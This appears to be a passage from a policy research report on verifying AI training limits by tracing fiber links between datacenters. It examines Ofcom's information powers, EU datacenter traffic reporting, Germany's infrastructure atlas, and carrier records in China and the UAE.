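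ATIS considered the process too expensive to sell as a normal service, but it looks cheap for a government that wants to verify a limit on AI training. At the same price per circuit, tracing 100 links would cost about $1 million, a thousandth of what Google agreed to pay Verizon for fiber. Prices have changed since 2006, but links between AI datacenters may also be easier to trace. The carriers had to follow the banks' small circuits through several layers of larger ones to reach the cable, and a pair of dark fibers has no such layers. If one carrier supplies the whole link, it already has all the information needed to trace it.

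The harder problem is knowing which circuits to trace. ATIS began with a list of circuits from a customer that wanted the carriers to find them, and every company involved had agreed to help. Someone looking for a hidden link would have neither a list nor the companies' cooperation.

ATIS recommended that carriers give all the segments of a circuit a common identifier and report changes to a central database. The carriers wanted outside money before they would build it. The study also found that a list of circuit numbers, circuit types and the buildings along the way was often enough to check the banks' routes, and cost much less to produce than street maps. Such a list would suit a monitor better than the InterTubes map does, because it would identify the buildings at both ends of a link and the carriers in between.

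## Britain and the European Union: data that regulators can order companies to supply

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, can order companies to hand over the kind of records that researchers in the United States had to piece together from court rulings and council papers. It has a regular use for this power because it reviews the country's telecoms markets about every five years, whereas the FCC collected fiber maps only once. The European Union has two newer sources of data. One law makes network owners disclose where their conduits run, and another makes operators of large datacenters report each site's bandwidth and annual data traffic, although the European Commission drew up plans in 2026 to stop requiring these two figures.

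### Ofcom's power to demand information

*Communications Act 2003, Section 135* (2003) gives Ofcom its main power to demand information. The power covers any communications provider, which in British law includes a company running a private network. It also covers companies that supply communications equipment, and anyone else who "appears to OFCOM to have information required by them" for Ofcom's work.

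The main weakness of dark-fiber records is that the carrier often doesn't know the data rate. Because the list is so broad, Ofcom could get around this by also questioning the company that sold the transmitters, which knows what it delivered, and the customer, which knows what it installed.

The law is stricter about why Ofcom asks. Ofcom can demand information only for its functions under the same chapter of the Act, such as analyzing markets, checking that companies obey their conditions, or assessing the security of public networks. It must give reasons for each demand, and the demand must be proportionate to how Ofcom will use the information. In its policy on information requests, Ofcom commits to using the answers for those functions. An order made solely to enforce a cap on AI training would probably not qualify today. However, five pieces of legislation have added to the list of permitted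 purposes since 2010, so a government that wanted to add another would have precedents.

Other amendments widened what Ofcom can ask for. Since 2011 it has been able to ask about a network's future development if that could affect the wholesale services competitors buy. Since October 2022 it has been able to order a company to produce, collect or keep security information that the company would not otherwise have. The 2022 power applies only to Ofcom's work on the security of public networks and services, so it would be hard to use for a developer's private link.

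A company that ignores a demand for information risks a fine of up to £2 million, or up to £10 million if the demand concerns security. Failing to comply can also be a crime, though prosecutors can't bring a case once Ofcom has fined the company for the same failure. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives false information faces up to two years in prison. For a company that spends billions on datacenters, the threat to individual managers is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

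Section 393 of the Act bars Ofcom from disclosing the information it collects about a particular business without consent for as long as that business operates. An official who breaks this rule commits a crime. The restriction also blocks freedom of information requests. The section allows exceptions for disclosures that help Ofcom or certain other public bodies do their work, for criminal investigations, and for compliance with Britain's international obligations, which could include a treaty. An older model for sending such data abroad is the Act's section *Information requested by EU bodies*, which covers requests from the European Commission and BEREC, the EU's body of telecoms regulators.

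### Leased lines and dark fiber in the 2026 review

Ofcom's *Promoting competition and investment in fibre networks* (2026), which concluded its Telecoms Access Review, sets rules for Britain's fixed networks from April 2026 to March 2031. Part of it covers leased lines, the dedicated connections that businesses and carriers rent. To decide how strictly to regulate Openreach, the part of BT that runs Britain's largest fixed network, Ofcom needed to know where other companies have fiber.

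An industry association's summary, techUK's *Ofcom publishes the final Telecoms Access Review 2026-31*, describes three regulated areas:

| Area | Share of postcode sectors | Main rule for Openreach |
|---|---|---|
| High Network Reach | 9% | Keep prices fair and reasonable |
| Area 2 | 54% | Sell leased lines that it runs itself, with prices capped at inflation |
| Area 3 | 34% | Offer dark fiber, with prices based on cost |

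The other 3% is probably mostly central London and Hull. Hull has its own dominant telephone company, and Ofcom's *Market definition and SMP assessment* leaves it to a separate review.

Ofcom separates Area 2 from Area 3 using a buffer distance, which is how far a rival would plausibly extend its network to reach a customer. An office 80 meters from a rival's fiber counts as a possible customer with a 100-meter buffer but not with a 50-meter one. Ofcom's *Further consultation on leased lines market analysis and various pricing issues* proposed a longer buffer because new evidence suggested that access to Openreach's ducts and poles could make such extensions easier than Ofcom had assumed. In its final decision, Ofcom made Area 3 smaller to reflect the greater potential for network building.

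Ofcom needs detailed data on where rivals' fiber runs and where customers are to do this calculation, so it must hold much more than the area boundaries it publishes. But the calculation only has to establish whether a rival could reach a building, so Ofcom doesn't need to know how many wavelengths a strand carries or whether the same AI developer has equipment at both ends.

In the review, dark fiber is mainly a product whose price Ofcom controls. Ofcom published a model of its cost, with inputs linked to a cost forecast. The price control covers Openreach's dark fiber in Area 3, where there is little competition, while Britain's largest cluster of datacenters is in west London and Slough. Price regulation therefore probably gives Ofcom the most reason to study dark fiber in places with few datacenters. This could change if developers build AI sites in remote areas to get electricity.

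### Conduit registers and Germany's infrastructure atlas

The EU's Gigabit Infrastructure Act, a 2024 regulation that mostly took effect in November 2025, is meant to make new networks cheaper by getting companies to share conduits, poles and similar structures. Each member state must therefore provide a single information point where builders can look up existing structures and planned construction. The entry for an existing structure must include at least its location and route, its type and current use, and a contact.

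Public bodies must supply this information, and so must operators of public telecoms networks and of energy, water and transport networks. Including energy, water and transport is useful because long-distance cables often follow those networks. But a company that builds conduit only for traffic between its own datacenters doesn't operate a public network, so the duty doesn't seem to apply to it.

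The Act's definition of physical infrastructure explicitly excludes cables, including dark fiber. An information point could therefore include every structure the Act covers without giving strand counts or listing the companies whose cables share a conduit. It would show routes more accurately than the InterTubes map, but it might contain less information about who uses them.

Germany's telecoms regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, has run an infrastructure atlas since 2009, long before the Act. Companies at first contributed data voluntarily, but the law now obliges owners and operators of telecoms, energy, water and transport networks to do so. The atlas covers fiber lines as well as empty conduit, which is more than the EU minimum requires.

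The public can't browse the detailed atlas, which is open mainly to companies and public bodies that are planning broadband projects and accept confidentiality terms. The Bundesnetzagentur can also leave out facilities, including parts of critical infrastructure, if showing them would endanger security. A major cable between two cities may well qualify, so even approved users may not see the routes most useful for links between datacenters.

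The atlas could also miss most private fiber even if it included every large German carrier. The number of contributing companies would then overstate its coverage of links between AI datacenters.

### What European datacenters have to report

A 2023 EU directive on energy efficiency requires datacenters with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report to a European database. Inside Energy & Environment's *New sustainability reporting requirements for data centers in the EU* (2024) lists the required data, including annual incoming and outgoing data traffic, floor area, power and energy use. An NVIDIA H100 chip and its share of the server need about 1.3 kilowatts, so 500 kilowatts can power fewer than 400 chips. Almost any site that mattered to a cap on computing power would be above the threshold.

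The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024). Its second annex defines four indicators of data traffic:

| Indicator | What the operator reports | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming bandwidth | Total provisioned bandwidth into the computer room, averaged over the year | Gigabytes per second |
| Outgoing bandwidth | The same for traffic leaving the room | Gigabytes per second |
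| Incoming traffic | All data that entered the room during the year | Exabytes (billions of gigabytes) |
| Outgoing traffic | All data that left the room during the year | Exabytes |

The two bandwidth indicators measure provisioned capacity, which American licensing files and carriers' announcements almost never include. They cover "all the connectivity capacity", so they should include private links as well as internet connections. The datacenter's operator, rather than a carrier, submits the reports, so they should also include links over dark fiber.

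Network capacity is harder to establish at colocation datacenters, where customers install their own equipment, because a customer may have bought a link that the building's operator knows little about. The operator may use figures from customers or telecoms companies. It may collect customers' figures anonymously, and then it might not know which customer has a large connection. Operators must keep a record of their measurement points and devices for at least ten years, which an inspector could check.

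The first reports, covering 2023, were due in September 2024, and later ones are due each May. The regulation let operators omit several energy and water figures from the first reports for technical reasons, but not traffic figures.

The Commission can see the figures for every site, and each member state can see those for sites on its territory. Both must keep them confidential. The public gets national and EU totals, such as the number of sites and their power, energy and water use, plus averages for efficiency. None of the four traffic indicators is on the list for publication.

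The directive seems to require more openness than the delegated regulation. The EUDCA, a trade association of European datacenter operators, points out that one of the directive's annexes has operators publish traffic data for each site, while the regulation treats the same data as confidential. The association says the two approaches are hard to reconcile and that what becomes public depends on each member state.

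Some site figures are public as a result. Verizon's *Information on the reporting data centre* (2026) gives the street address, owner, operator and 2025 figures for a colocation datacenter in Saint-Denis, near Paris. The site received 0.00017 exabytes and sent 0.00019. Its provisioned bandwidth each way is unclear because the row is labeled "Gbps" (gigabits per second), but the entry is "1.82 GBps" (gigabytes per second). A gigabyte is eight gigabits, so the capacity could be either 1.8 or 14.6 gigabits per second. The site received about 43 megabits per second on average, a small fraction of either figure.

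Another pair of entries is questionable. Verizon reports 763.81 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, about two-thirds of which belongs to customers, and says this equipment used 6,690,976 kilowatt-hours of energy. That is exactly what the equipment would use if it ran at full power for all 8,760 hours of the year. Someone evidently calculated one figure from the other, although the regulation treats them as separate indicators. An inspector could find such problems without visiting the site.

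Many operators report too little data for others to check. According to the Uptime Institute's *UII Update 411* (2025), the number of datacenters reporting in the Netherlands was well below three outside estimates of the total, which ranged from 184 to 289 and may include sites under 500 kilowatts. Of the reporting facilities, 27% left out their total and computing energy use. These facilities had 48% of the reported floor space, making them about two and a half times as large as the others on average. The institute expects similar problems in other countries. Since the scheme is mainly about energy, there is little reason to think that operators reported traffic more carefully.

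### What a site total shows about one link

The totals are most useful for ruling out links. A connection from site A to site B can't carry more data than A sends or B receives. Even on the more generous reading, the Saint-Denis site would need about 18 minutes to send the 16 terabits in one full exchange of a trillion-parameter model, so it can't be half of a pair that synchronises every few seconds.

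Very large totals would at least identify sites that warrant further questions. The table shows what each of two sites would report if they trained a trillion-parameter model together all year. The conventional case assumes a new batch every five seconds, and the low-communication case uses the range of 34 to 170 gigabits per second estimated from Google's experiments.

| Site | Bandwidth each way (gigabytes per second) | Traffic each way (exabytes per year) |
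|---|---|---|
| Conventional training over one fiber pair | 3,750 | 12.6 |
| Low-communication training over one wavelength | 50 | 0.13 to 0.67 |
| Ordinary cloud traffic averaging 1 terabit per second | At least 125 | 3.9 |

Conventional training would stand out at most sites, because it would produce over 60,000 times the traffic of the Saint-Denis datacenter. A low-communication run would be easy to miss at a busy cloud site. It would add 3% to 17% to the ordinary traffic in the last row, and an increase of that size could just as well be normal growth.

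Even a conspicuous total doesn't show where the data went. Ten datacenters would report 20 traffic totals, one incoming and one outgoing for each site. There are 90 possible flows from one of the ten to another, plus 20 between the ten and everywhere else, and many combinations of these 110 flows would produce the same 20 totals. Two sites with nearly identical incoming and outgoing traffic might be exchanging gradients with each other, or each might be exchanging data with a third site outside the EU, which doesn't report.

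The totals don't show distance either. An operator has to file separately for each datacenter on a campus, so a cable between two of them could produce the same figures as one across Germany. But a single datacenter may consist of several buildings, and connections among those might not count. An operator could therefore change its totals by treating neighboring buildings as one datacenter, although it can't do this with sites in different places.

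An annual average doesn't show when during the year capacity was added. A 30-terabit-per-second link turned on December 1 would add only about 2.5 terabits per second to that year's average bandwidth. The Commission might not see the figure until the following May, and a 100-day training run could be over by then.

### The plan to delete the traffic indicators

In March 2026 the European Commission drafted a scheme to give datacenters energy labels like those on household appliances. The draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/…* (2026), would remove the traffic indicators from the reporting rules. The Commission explained that the label wouldn't use them and that reporting them had caused difficulties for some parts of the industry. The Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026) makes the change with the words "point 3 is deleted". Some objections to the reporting rules went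 beyond traffic. DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*, a law firm's analysis, says that the most notable problems were confidentiality and commercial sensitivity.

The final text probably still omits the traffic indicators. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) lists the main changes in a revised draft from July, and restoring those indicators isn't among them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026) followed on September 21. Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme* reports that the European Parliament and Council had two months to respond to the approved rules.

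The directive still refers to annual traffic, and the Commission's regulation can't repeal it. But the directive doesn't list provisioned bandwidth, so that figure would disappear from EU reporting. Provisioned bandwidth is more useful than annual traffic for finding a link before anyone uses it.

Under the March draft of the new scheme, public labels would give each datacenter's name, operator, region, size category and opening date. Linklaters says that the first labels are due by August 15, 2027, and that sites supporting defense and civil protection are exempt. The labels could become a good list of possible endpoints, but they would be vague about size because the top category covers everything above 10 megawatts, from a modest site to the largest AI campus.

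It would also give locations less precisely. Operators currently report the municipality, while the March draft asks for a larger statistical region. For Verizon's site, this would replace the town of Saint-Denis with the surrounding département, home to more than 1.6 million people. Readers could often still find the building from the name on the label.

### What the regulators could answer on request

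The table compares what a government could learn from each source about a link between two named datacenters. The first column assumes that Ofcom has a lawful purpose for asking.

| Question | Ofcom, by order | Germany's atlas | EU datacenter database before the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the link exist? | Can ask the operators and carriers | Shows structures and fiber that could carry it | Shows whether each site has enough bandwidth |
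| Where does it end? | Can ask for both buildings | Shows routes, except withheld ones | Shows the municipality of each site, but no connections |
| Who uses it? | Can ask the carrier and its customer | Identifies the owner or operator of the infrastructure | Names the site's owner and operator, but not colocation customers |
| What is its capacity? | Can ask for strands and installed equipment | No reliable answer | Gives the total for all connections |
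| When did it start? | Can ask for contract and delivery dates | No reliable answer | Gives the site's opening date |
| Who may see the record? | Ofcom, with limited exceptions | Approved users | The Commission and the member state |

Regulators in EU countries have powers broadly similar to Ofcom's. The EU's telecoms code lets them demand information from carriers and, if that isn't enough, from companies in closely related sectors. The Digital Networks Act, which the Commission proposed in January 2026, would replace the code with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, which could make these powers more uniform. But the proposal deals mainly with authorisation, radio spectrum and the move from copper to fiber, so it's unlikely to create a register of links between datacenters.

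None of these sources routinely produces a list of which datacenters have dedicated connections to one another. The EU could get one by asking operators, on a form they already fill in, which other datacenters each site is directly connected to and at what capacity. Each link between two reporting sites would then appear in both sites' answers, and officials could follow up where the answers differed.

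## China and the United Arab Emirates: records where the state owns the carriers

European regulators can order carriers to hand over records, but they have to know whom to ask and what to ask for. In China and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the state also owns most of the carriers. Ownership should make it easier for the government to learn about links between datacenters, but rules about who may build fiber seem to matter more in practice. Ownership should also make the government's account of those links harder for foreigners to trust. How far they can trust the records depends largely on whether anyone outside the government's reach has copies.

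### Who owns the carriers and who may build

China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom carry most of China's long-distance traffic, and each has a state-owned parent. China Mobile's parent owns 68.67% of it, according to its *Interim Report 2026*. China Unicom's *Annual Report 2025* shows that public investors own 20.1% of the company listed in Hong Kong and companies in the state-owned group own the rest. Outside investors also own 63.5% of a second listed company in the middle of the ownership chain, so the parent controls the business but has an economic share of only about 52%.

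China's Telecommunications Regulations reserve "basic" telecom services for companies in which the state holds at least 51%. The official catalogue classifies building fiber or circuits to rent or sell as a basic service. Datacenter and cloud companies hold a different license. A 2017 government notice forbids them to build transmission lines without permission or to use lines from unlicensed suppliers, so a Chinese cloud company generally has to lease lines from a state-controlled carrier to connect two cities.

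This rule prevents much of the gap found in American records, where Meta or Microsoft can lay its own cable without any carrier knowing. If Alibaba lawfully connects two of its datacenters in different provinces, a carrier should have a contract showing where the line ends. As elsewhere, a carrier that supplied dark fiber might not know the data rate.

In the UAE, a federal investment fund owns 60% of e& (formerly Etisalat) and just over half of du. These two companies run the country's fixed public networks, so a cloud company normally buys links between cities from one of them.

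The Emirati government also has ties to the customers. Khazna, the country's main datacenter operator, names the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 as its majority shareholder and the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX as a minority one. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. e& has sold its stake in Khazna but still supplies it with what the company calls "AI-grade connectivity".

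### What the Chinese ministry collects

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) licenses China's carriers and collects more information about their networks than the FCC does. Under security rules from 2010, carriers divide their public networks into units, rate each unit by importance and register it. The registration covers the unit's topology (how its parts connect), its main hardware and the location of key facilities. Carriers must also describe their network construction in an annual report on their license.

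The published rules don't require carriers to list the customers on each cable. The ministry could presumably get such a list, since it regulates the carriers and another arm of the government appoints their senior managers.

National planning gives officials a further reason to collect data on links. In 2022 China launched "East Data, West Computing", a program to move computing work from the crowded east to western regions with cheaper power. It designates eight hub regions, including Inner Mongolia, Guizhou and the area around Beijing. *400G全光骨干网拉开商用序幕* (Zhang, 2023), a report in an electronics industry newspaper, describes 2024 and 2025 as the years for building direct networks between east and west.

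A government plan from October 2023 set a target for these networks to keep the delay between datacenter clusters in different hubs to at most 1.5 times the theoretical minimum by 2025. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through fiber, so the limit for two clusters that far apart would be 7.5 milliseconds each way. To check whether carriers met the target, officials would need the measured delay between each pair of clusters, but not the capacity. The delay is a fair indication of how direct the route is.

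MIIT went further in May 2025 with a plan for "computing interconnection". The ministry's explanation of the plan, *提升我国公共算力使用效率和服务水平* (2025), describes giving computing resources standard identifiers so that users can find and use them, whoever owns them. A national platform would issue the identifiers and monitor how the resources operate, according to GMT8 Press' *Construct regional and industry computing power interconnection platform* (2025). Huanqiu's news report *互联互通推动算力随需获取* gives deadlines of 2026 for the standards and 2028 for connecting public computing nationwide.

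A working register of this kind would provide a good list of endpoints, and the monitoring data might show which sites work together. But the plan covers "public" computing, meaning capacity that owners offer to others, so a developer that keeps a cluster for its own models may have no reason to register it.

The carriers are building similar systems. China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) describes a scheduling platform called Xirang, with more than 118.8 exaflops of AI computing (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second). China Telecom itself owns 70.8 exaflops. If the two figures use the same measure, about 48 exaflops belong to other organisations that have connected their machines. Xirang assigns jobs to sites, so its logs, unlike a fiber contract, could show that one job ran at two sites.

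### What outsiders can read

The New York Stock Exchange delisted all three Chinese carriers in 2021, so investors now rely mainly on their filings in Hong Kong and Shanghai. Like Lumen's accounts, these filings report what matters to the share price. China Mobile says that the average delay between its computing nodes has fallen below 12 milliseconds. The average path could be as long as 2,400 km if that figure is one-way, or 1,200 km if it is round-trip. In either case, an average over a whole network is weak evidence about any one link.

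China Unicom's annual report gives a more specific figure but describes it in two ways. The company reports adding more than 9,000 km to its backbone cable network in one passage and over 9,000 km of "lit fibre" in another. The first would be route length, but the second could be the combined length of the strands, such as 90 strands on a 100 km route. The company was probably describing the same cables both times, but an outsider can't tell which wording is right.

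Official statistics are even more general. MIIT's *2025年我国电信业务总量同比增长9.1%* (2026) reports telecom revenue of 1.75 trillion yuan for 2025, including 450.8 billion from cloud computing, datacenters and other newer businesses. These national totals would hardly change if a carrier connected two very large AI sites.

Procurement papers can be far more detailed, because Chinese public bodies publish some of their contracts. In *中国（上海）自贸区基础云平台2026年建设项目的合同*, the Pudong big data center, a district agency in Shanghai, agrees to pay China Mobile's local subsidiary 50,679,937.92 yuan (about $7 million) for a cloud platform. The contract gives the one-year term, the street address for the service and the names of both sides' contacts. Lumen has published nothing comparable about its contracts with AI companies. But the Pudong agency published its contract because it was spending public money, and a private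 developer leasing fiber from the same carrier would not have to.

### A tender for 11,190 ports

The carriers also publish notices of bulk equipment purchases, and these notices are the best public evidence of capacity on China's long-distance networks. In late 2023 China Mobile invited bids for a trial network between provinces that would carry 400 gigabits per second on each wavelength. According to Zhang, this was the first bulk purchase of such equipment by a carrier. The notice listed 1,910 transmission devices and 11,190 line ports, at a total price of about 3.63 billion yuan (roughly $500 million).

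A line port sends and receives one wavelength. Each wavelength needs a port at both ends, so 11,190 ports can support at most 5,595 wavelengths, or about 2,240 terabits per second. Huawei's *全系列400G/800G解决方案*, a sales brochure that features China Mobile's network, gives the capacity of one line as 80 wavelengths, or 32 terabits per second. The ports would fill about 70 such lines. Each line's capacity is close to the planning figure for American routes, 30 terabits per second per fiber pair.

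| What a customer might use | Ports needed | Share of the order |
|---|---|---|
| One wavelength (400 gigabits per second) | 2 | 0.02% |
| One full line (32 terabits per second) | 160 | 1.4% |
| All the wavelengths the order allows | 11,190 | 100% |

Conventional training of a trillion-parameter model, which needs one or two fiber pairs, would take up a noticeable part of this order. The low-communication version would fit on one wavelength and use two ports out of 11,190. (A very long route may need equipment along the way that receives the signal and sends it out afresh. Each such stop uses two more ports, so the true number of end-to-end wavelengths could be lower.)

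The order gives provisioned capacity only for the network as a whole. Zhang's report of the notice lists no routes. The ports could be spread evenly over the country or concentrated on a few busy corridors, and some may be spares. Wavelengths can also pass through a city as light without using a port there, so even a list of ports by city would be consistent with several paths.

Suppliers disclosed some of the missing geography. The equipment maker ZTE announced that the first link of the network runs from Beijing to Inner Mongolia. Huawei's brochure maps the hub regions and gives a total link length of more than 190,000 km. China Mobile later reported that the finished backbone covered all eight hubs and more than 135 cities. Together, these sources show that China Mobile can connect any hub to any other at high capacity, the goal set in the national plan, but none identifies a datacenter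 or a customer.

An earlier tender was even less specific about location. TelecomLead's *ZTE wins backbone transport network deal from China Mobile* says only that the equipment was for an "eastern" and a "western" network. ZTE had previously built two western networks covering 20 provinces and municipalities and about 80% of China's land area.

### Laws on secrets and data

Chinese law gives carriers several reasons to keep network records private. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, lets officials classify information if its release could harm national security or interests. A cable route that serves the armed forces is an obvious candidate. Most commercial routes probably don't qualify, but a foreigner can't check what officials have classified.

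The broader rules on "important data" require a company to pass a government security assessment before sending such data abroad. Regulations in force since January 2025 define it as data of a certain field, region, precision or scale that could directly endanger national security, the economy or public safety if someone leaked or misused it. A map of the whole backbone would very likely meet this definition, though a street-level map of one cable might not.

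MIIT's data rules, in force since 2023, require telecom companies to identify their important data and register a catalogue of it. The catalogue gives the type and amount of data, how the company uses it and whether it goes abroad. It doesn't include the data itself, but the ministry can at least see which carrier holds which maps.

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids any organisation in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. A company that breaks this rule risks a fine of up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million and the loss of its license if the consequences are serious. The article also requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests for such data under the treaties China has joined, or on the basis of reciprocity.

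Article 36 might not apply directly to a treaty body that monitors AI training, because such a body is neither a court nor a police force. The rules on important data probably would. Under either set of rules, the Chinese government could approve the transfer, but a carrier could not share its records without that approval. Any official record would therefore go through the government before reaching a foreign inspector. A British carrier, by contrast, can normally choose to publish its own maps.

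### Training tests between Chinese datacenters

Chinese carriers have been fairly open about how far apart they have trained models and how well it worked, which American companies mostly keep quiet. They have a commercial interest in sharing this, since training across sites would create demand for their networks. In *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书*, a white paper from Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2025) explain the demand much as Microsoft does. They expect models with trillions of parameters to need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, and think putting that many in one cluster would cause serious technical and energy problems.

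| Test | Chips | Model size (parameters) | Length of fiber | Speed compared with one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom, within Tianjin | 1,024 | 175 billion | 120 km | Over 95% |
| China Telecom, Tianjin to Beijing | 1,024 | 177 billion | 500 km | 97% to 99% |
| China Unicom, four places | Three types, number not given | About 10 billion and 100 billion | Thousands of km | 90% and 85% |

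The distances reported for these tests are longer than the distances between the sites. Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes the Industry's First 1024-GPUs Distributed Lossless AI Computing Cluster* explains that the 120 km in the Tianjin test came from "multiple loopbacks", meaning the signal went back and forth between the sites. The 500 km in the other test was also a loop, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*. The loop ran between Wuqing, a district of Tianjin, and Yinghai in Beijing, and the centers of those two cities are only about 120 km apart.

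A loop is a reasonable test of the technology, because the light has to cross the same length of glass, but it is poor evidence of where a link runs. *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which appears to describe the Tianjin test, states that the two datacenters were "120 km apart" and that the long-distance connection reduced performance by 3%. A reader relying on the journal article alone would look for the second site in the wrong place, even though nobody had tried to hide it.

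The 500 km test also shows how little capacity such a link can use. The link between the sites had a bandwidth of 3.2 terabits per second, which four wavelengths of 800 gigabits per second can carry. The chips' own network had 102.4 terabits per second, 32 times as much. At 2 bytes per parameter, exchanging all 177 billion of the model's parameters over the link would take about 0.9 seconds. The real traffic may have been quite different, because China Telecom also used pipeline parallelism, in which each site holds different layers of the model and passes on intermediate results.

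The longer link's higher efficiency doesn't show that it worked better, because China Telecom had changed the setup between the tests. A carrier that reports its own results can also choose the baseline. The Unicom row is the weakest because its figures come from 0dev's *China Unicom reaches 45 EFLOPS in AI computing, plans 17.5B yuan*, a machine-written news summary. China Unicom (2026) reports "cross-region mixed training" in large-scale production but gives no distances. Its claim is believable because the DeepLink project joined cities more than 1,500 km apart.

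In the Tianjin test, losing a single 800-gigabit wavelength cut computing efficiency by more than 40%, and a fiber break lasting more than a tenth of a second could stop the training. China Telecom therefore set up the network to switch to another route within 50 milliseconds. A developer that trains this way will want a backup path between the same two buildings, which leaves a second set of records for a monitor to check.

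China Telecom has also proposed setting up and removing wavelengths within minutes, so that customers can share them at different times of day. That would make records harder to use, because an inspector who asked on Monday morning for a list of the wavelengths between two datacenters might miss one that had run all weekend. The carrier's log of changes would show it, if the carrier kept the log long enough.

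### Links to the Abu Dhabi campus

The UAE's largest AI project is a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first large cluster, Stargate UAE, is planned to have 1 gigawatt of capacity. *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), a statement on the UAE president's website (mohamedbinzayed.ae), names G42 as the builder, OpenAI and Oracle as the operators, and Cisco as a supplier of connectivity. It doesn't name a carrier for the links to other sites.

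The UAE's telecom regulator, the TDRA, publishes its licenses and regulations along with national statistics such as subscription counts. It appears to have published nothing on fiber to the campus. Its licenses require the carriers to supply information on request, so it can probably get these details from them.

The carriers publish their products but not their routes. e& advertises *AI Opti Connect*, a dedicated long-distance fiber service for hyperscalers "connecting data centers across the UAE". The service is for customers without their own optical engineers, so e& runs the equipment, installs the amplifiers and monitors the line around the clock. e& would therefore know the capacity of each link and the addresses at both ends. Large American companies might prefer dark fiber, which customers lease unlit and run with their own equipment.

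Gulf carriers publish much more about international routes, perhaps because they need foreign customers for them. Fortune's *The Gulf AI boom is driving the race to control the data highways* (2026) reports that the Saudi carrier STC and the Qatari carrier Ooredoo are building a 1,931 km land cable from Jeddah through the main datacenter clusters in Riyadh, on a two-year schedule. Nothing as specific seems to be public about the last few miles to the Abu Dhabi campus.

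The campus is much easier to study than its connections. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated in November 2026, uses satellite images, company statements and the supply of chips to project 1,000 megawatts of computing equipment by early 2028, equivalent to about 2 million NVIDIA H100 chips. Fiber to the site would be underground, and satellite images can't show whether it is lit.

Possible partners for the campus are easy to list because datacenter operators publish their locations. S&P Global (2025) counts 25 Khazna facilities with more than 360 megawatts in operation, and a 100-megawatt AI site under construction in Ajman. The 25 facilities form 300 possible pairs with each other and 25 more with the campus. One company, part of the group building the campus, could say which of these pairs are directly connected.

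### Gaps in the governments' own records

State ownership doesn't seem to give the Chinese government a full picture. CAICT's *算力互联网体系架构研究报告* (2026), a report from MIIT's research institute, says that computing resources remain hard to find, dispatch and use well. It describes separate networks that carriers and other organisations have built for single industries or regions. The complaint is mainly about matching users with spare chips, so it doesn't prove that the ministry lacks cable maps, but it does show that the data are spread across many unconnected systems.

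The Chongqing government's draft plan for 2025 to 2027, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案*, aims to connect the city's scheduling platform to those of other provinces. It sets a target of one connection in 2025 and five by 2027. Mainland China has 31 provincial-level governments.

Some long-distance networks don't belong to the three carriers. State Grid, which runs most of China's power network, has fiber along its transmission lines. It also has a telecom subsidiary that owns 2.4% of China Communications Services, which builds networks for the carriers. That company's *Shareholding Structure* lists the subsidiary alongside the parents of all three carriers. AI datacenters in western China are built where power is available, so State Grid's fiber may well pass close to them.

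The ministry probably knows much less about private networks, because its 2010 registration rules cover only public ones. But the Telecommunications Regulations require its consent before anyone builds a nationwide private network, so it should at least know that the large ones exist. The Chinese military also has its own fiber, and is very unlikely to report strand counts to a civilian ministry.

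Research networks are another exception. Tom's Hardware's *China switches on CENI research network with 72TB transfer test across 1000km* describes a state-backed experimental network in 40 cities. The test transferred 72 terabytes, equal to 36 full exchanges of a trillion-parameter model. A separate university project opened a backbone channel of 1.2 terabits per second in 2023, which could carry one such exchange in about 13 seconds. That is too slow for conventional training but more than fast enough for low-communication training.

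The UAE has similar gaps on a smaller scale. AD Ports Group (2026), which runs Abu Dhabi's ports, says its own land network now exceeds 1,000 km after an extension with e&. The network carries sensor data and video between ports and warehouses, but one of that length could also connect datacenters. One of Khazna's facilities is in Zayed Military City, where an inspector would find it harder to visit than one in a Dubai office park, but the location doesn't show that the facility does military work or uses a military network.

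State ownership therefore makes it easy for each government to question its main carriers, but each still has the usual problem of finding out what everyone else has built. China's rule that cloud companies must lease their lines probably does more than state ownership to make the carriers' records complete. A country with private carriers could adopt the same rule.

### Why others might doubt the records

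The FCC checked buyers' answers against sellers', a method that relied on the two having different interests. If a government controls both, matching answers are much weaker evidence. For example, if e& and G42 both reported no link between the Abu Dhabi campus and another G42 site, their agreement would give an outsider little reason to believe that no link exists.

China's main AI developers are private companies, but their records may not be much of an independent check on those of the state-owned carriers. Officials could tell a carrier and its customer what to say, and China's data laws would stop either from contradicting the official version abroad. Auditors in Hong Kong examine the carriers' accounts, but they look for financial irregularities, not for cables left out of the records.

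A government can also arrange for private carriers to hide a link, although more people outside the government would have to know about it. American carriers secretly helped the National Security Agency collect communications after 2001, and in 2008 Congress gave them immunity from lawsuits over it.

There are also some independent checks on Chinese records. Some of the information about China Mobile's network routes came from ZTE and Huawei, which wanted credit for their equipment, and an account of the Tianjin test revealed a loop that the journal article had left out. Companies that compete for customers and prestige publish overlapping facts, and someone who collects enough of them can find contradictions. This works for links that the companies are proud of, but they presumably would not announce a secret one.

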